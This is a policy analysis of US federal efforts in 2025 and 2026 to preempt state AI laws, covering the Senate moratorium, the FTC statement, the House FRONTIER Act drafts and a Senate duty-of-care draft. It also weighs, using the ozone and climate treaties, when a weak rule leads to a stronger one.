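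Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules by early December 2026, despite many attempts. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November 2025.

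| Date | Proposal | Demands on AI developers | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senate moratorium (removed) | None | No AI laws for ten years |
| December 2025 | Executive order | None | Lawsuits, and loss of some broadband money, over "onerous" laws |
| March 2026 | White House framework | A "minimally burdensome" standard | National standard would replace state rules |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (House draft) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | No laws on model development for three years |
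| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement (proposed) | Nothing new | Laws that conflict with federal rules would give way |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | No new duties on developers in these areas |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Duty of care; government could block unsafe models | State AI laws overridden |

The moratorium is the clearest example of preemption without protection, since it would have blocked state rules without replacing them. The Federal Trade Commission voted two to none to propose a subtler version, a statement under which state laws such as Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever they clashed with federal rules. In effect, existing consumer protection law, which places no new duties on AI developers, would displace a state law that did. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency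 has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Federal pressure may have weakened or stopped state AI rules even without a federal statute. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. But Colorado's governor had wanted to delay the original law a year earlier, so federal pressure was not the only reason. In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill on the most advanced AI models died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

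The House proposals would require more of developers in return. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. According to a fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, up from about $15 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections among the draft's other duties. Independent companies would carry out the audits, regularly evaluating whether a developer's precautions are adequate, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. State laws on how people use or deploy AI would remain in force, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*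 (2026).

The two representatives revised the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but states could still protect children and apply their general laws. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption and said the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

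Trahan proposed a further change on 19 November, which her office calls "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the bill does would remain in force, and the bill would override weaker ones. Courts or regulators would still have to decide which laws are more protective. It isn't obvious, for example, which rule is stricter if a state requires incident reports within a day but with little detail, and the federal rule allows two weeks for a full report.

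Supporters of a single national standard include the White House and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that preempting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The cost of complying with many different laws is a fair concern for small firms, but it is a weaker objection to rules that cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, since only a few large developers train them.

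Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, published a draft in March that would limit state rules on AI development while keeping some consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The September draft goes furthest both in overriding state laws and in regulating AI firms. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to stop a release, along with an override of state AI laws. This would replace state laws with a rule stricter than any of them, at least on paper, so it would not be a substitution effect in the sense used here. Its effect on protection would depend on how willing the government was to block models.

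Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a ceiling with few federal duties less likely to pass there.

### What seems to separate the two effects

Judging by the ozone treaties, a weak rule is more likely to lead to a stronger one if it has its own procedure for revision. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments could speed up the timetable by a two-thirds vote, without a new treaty. A fixed date for the next decision also helps, because opponents can't block a stronger rule just by keeping it off the agenda. The European Commission reviews the EU's list of banned practices every year, although adding a ban still takes a new law.

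Revision works better when someone has the staff and data to show what needs changing. The ozone panels could report on both the damage and the cost of substitutes. A ban on a use that no firm plans generates almost no such data, because there are no violations to count and nobody is paying to comply. A legislature could compensate by also requiring incident reports or funding a body to watch for the forbidden use. The House proposals would do some of this through incident reports, and the June draft would also have expanded the government's testing body.

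The third condition is that the rule doesn't bar stricter ones elsewhere. If California can go beyond a federal minimum, other states and Congress can see what the stricter rule costs and whether it works, which they would have to guess if federal law barred it. A time limit on the bar, such as the three years in the June draft, makes it less harmful, but three years is a long time in AI, and Congress could extend the limit.

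These conditions are clearly not enough. The UN climate convention of 1992 had a secretariat, yearly conferences and a large scientific panel to draw on, and it let any country do more than it required. Governments followed it with the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, but global emissions kept rising for decades. Fossil fuels were much harder to replace than CFCs, which were made by a few chemical companies and soon had substitutes.

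Selection is also a problem here, as it is with compliance. Governments that expect to tighten a rule have more reason to write a revision procedure into it, and opponents of stricter rules have more reason to ask for preemption. A revision procedure may therefore partly reflect an existing intention to tighten the rule. Even so, when a slack ban passes and nobody has yet had a reason to break it, a revision procedure is one of the few available signs of whether the ban will lead to stronger rules.
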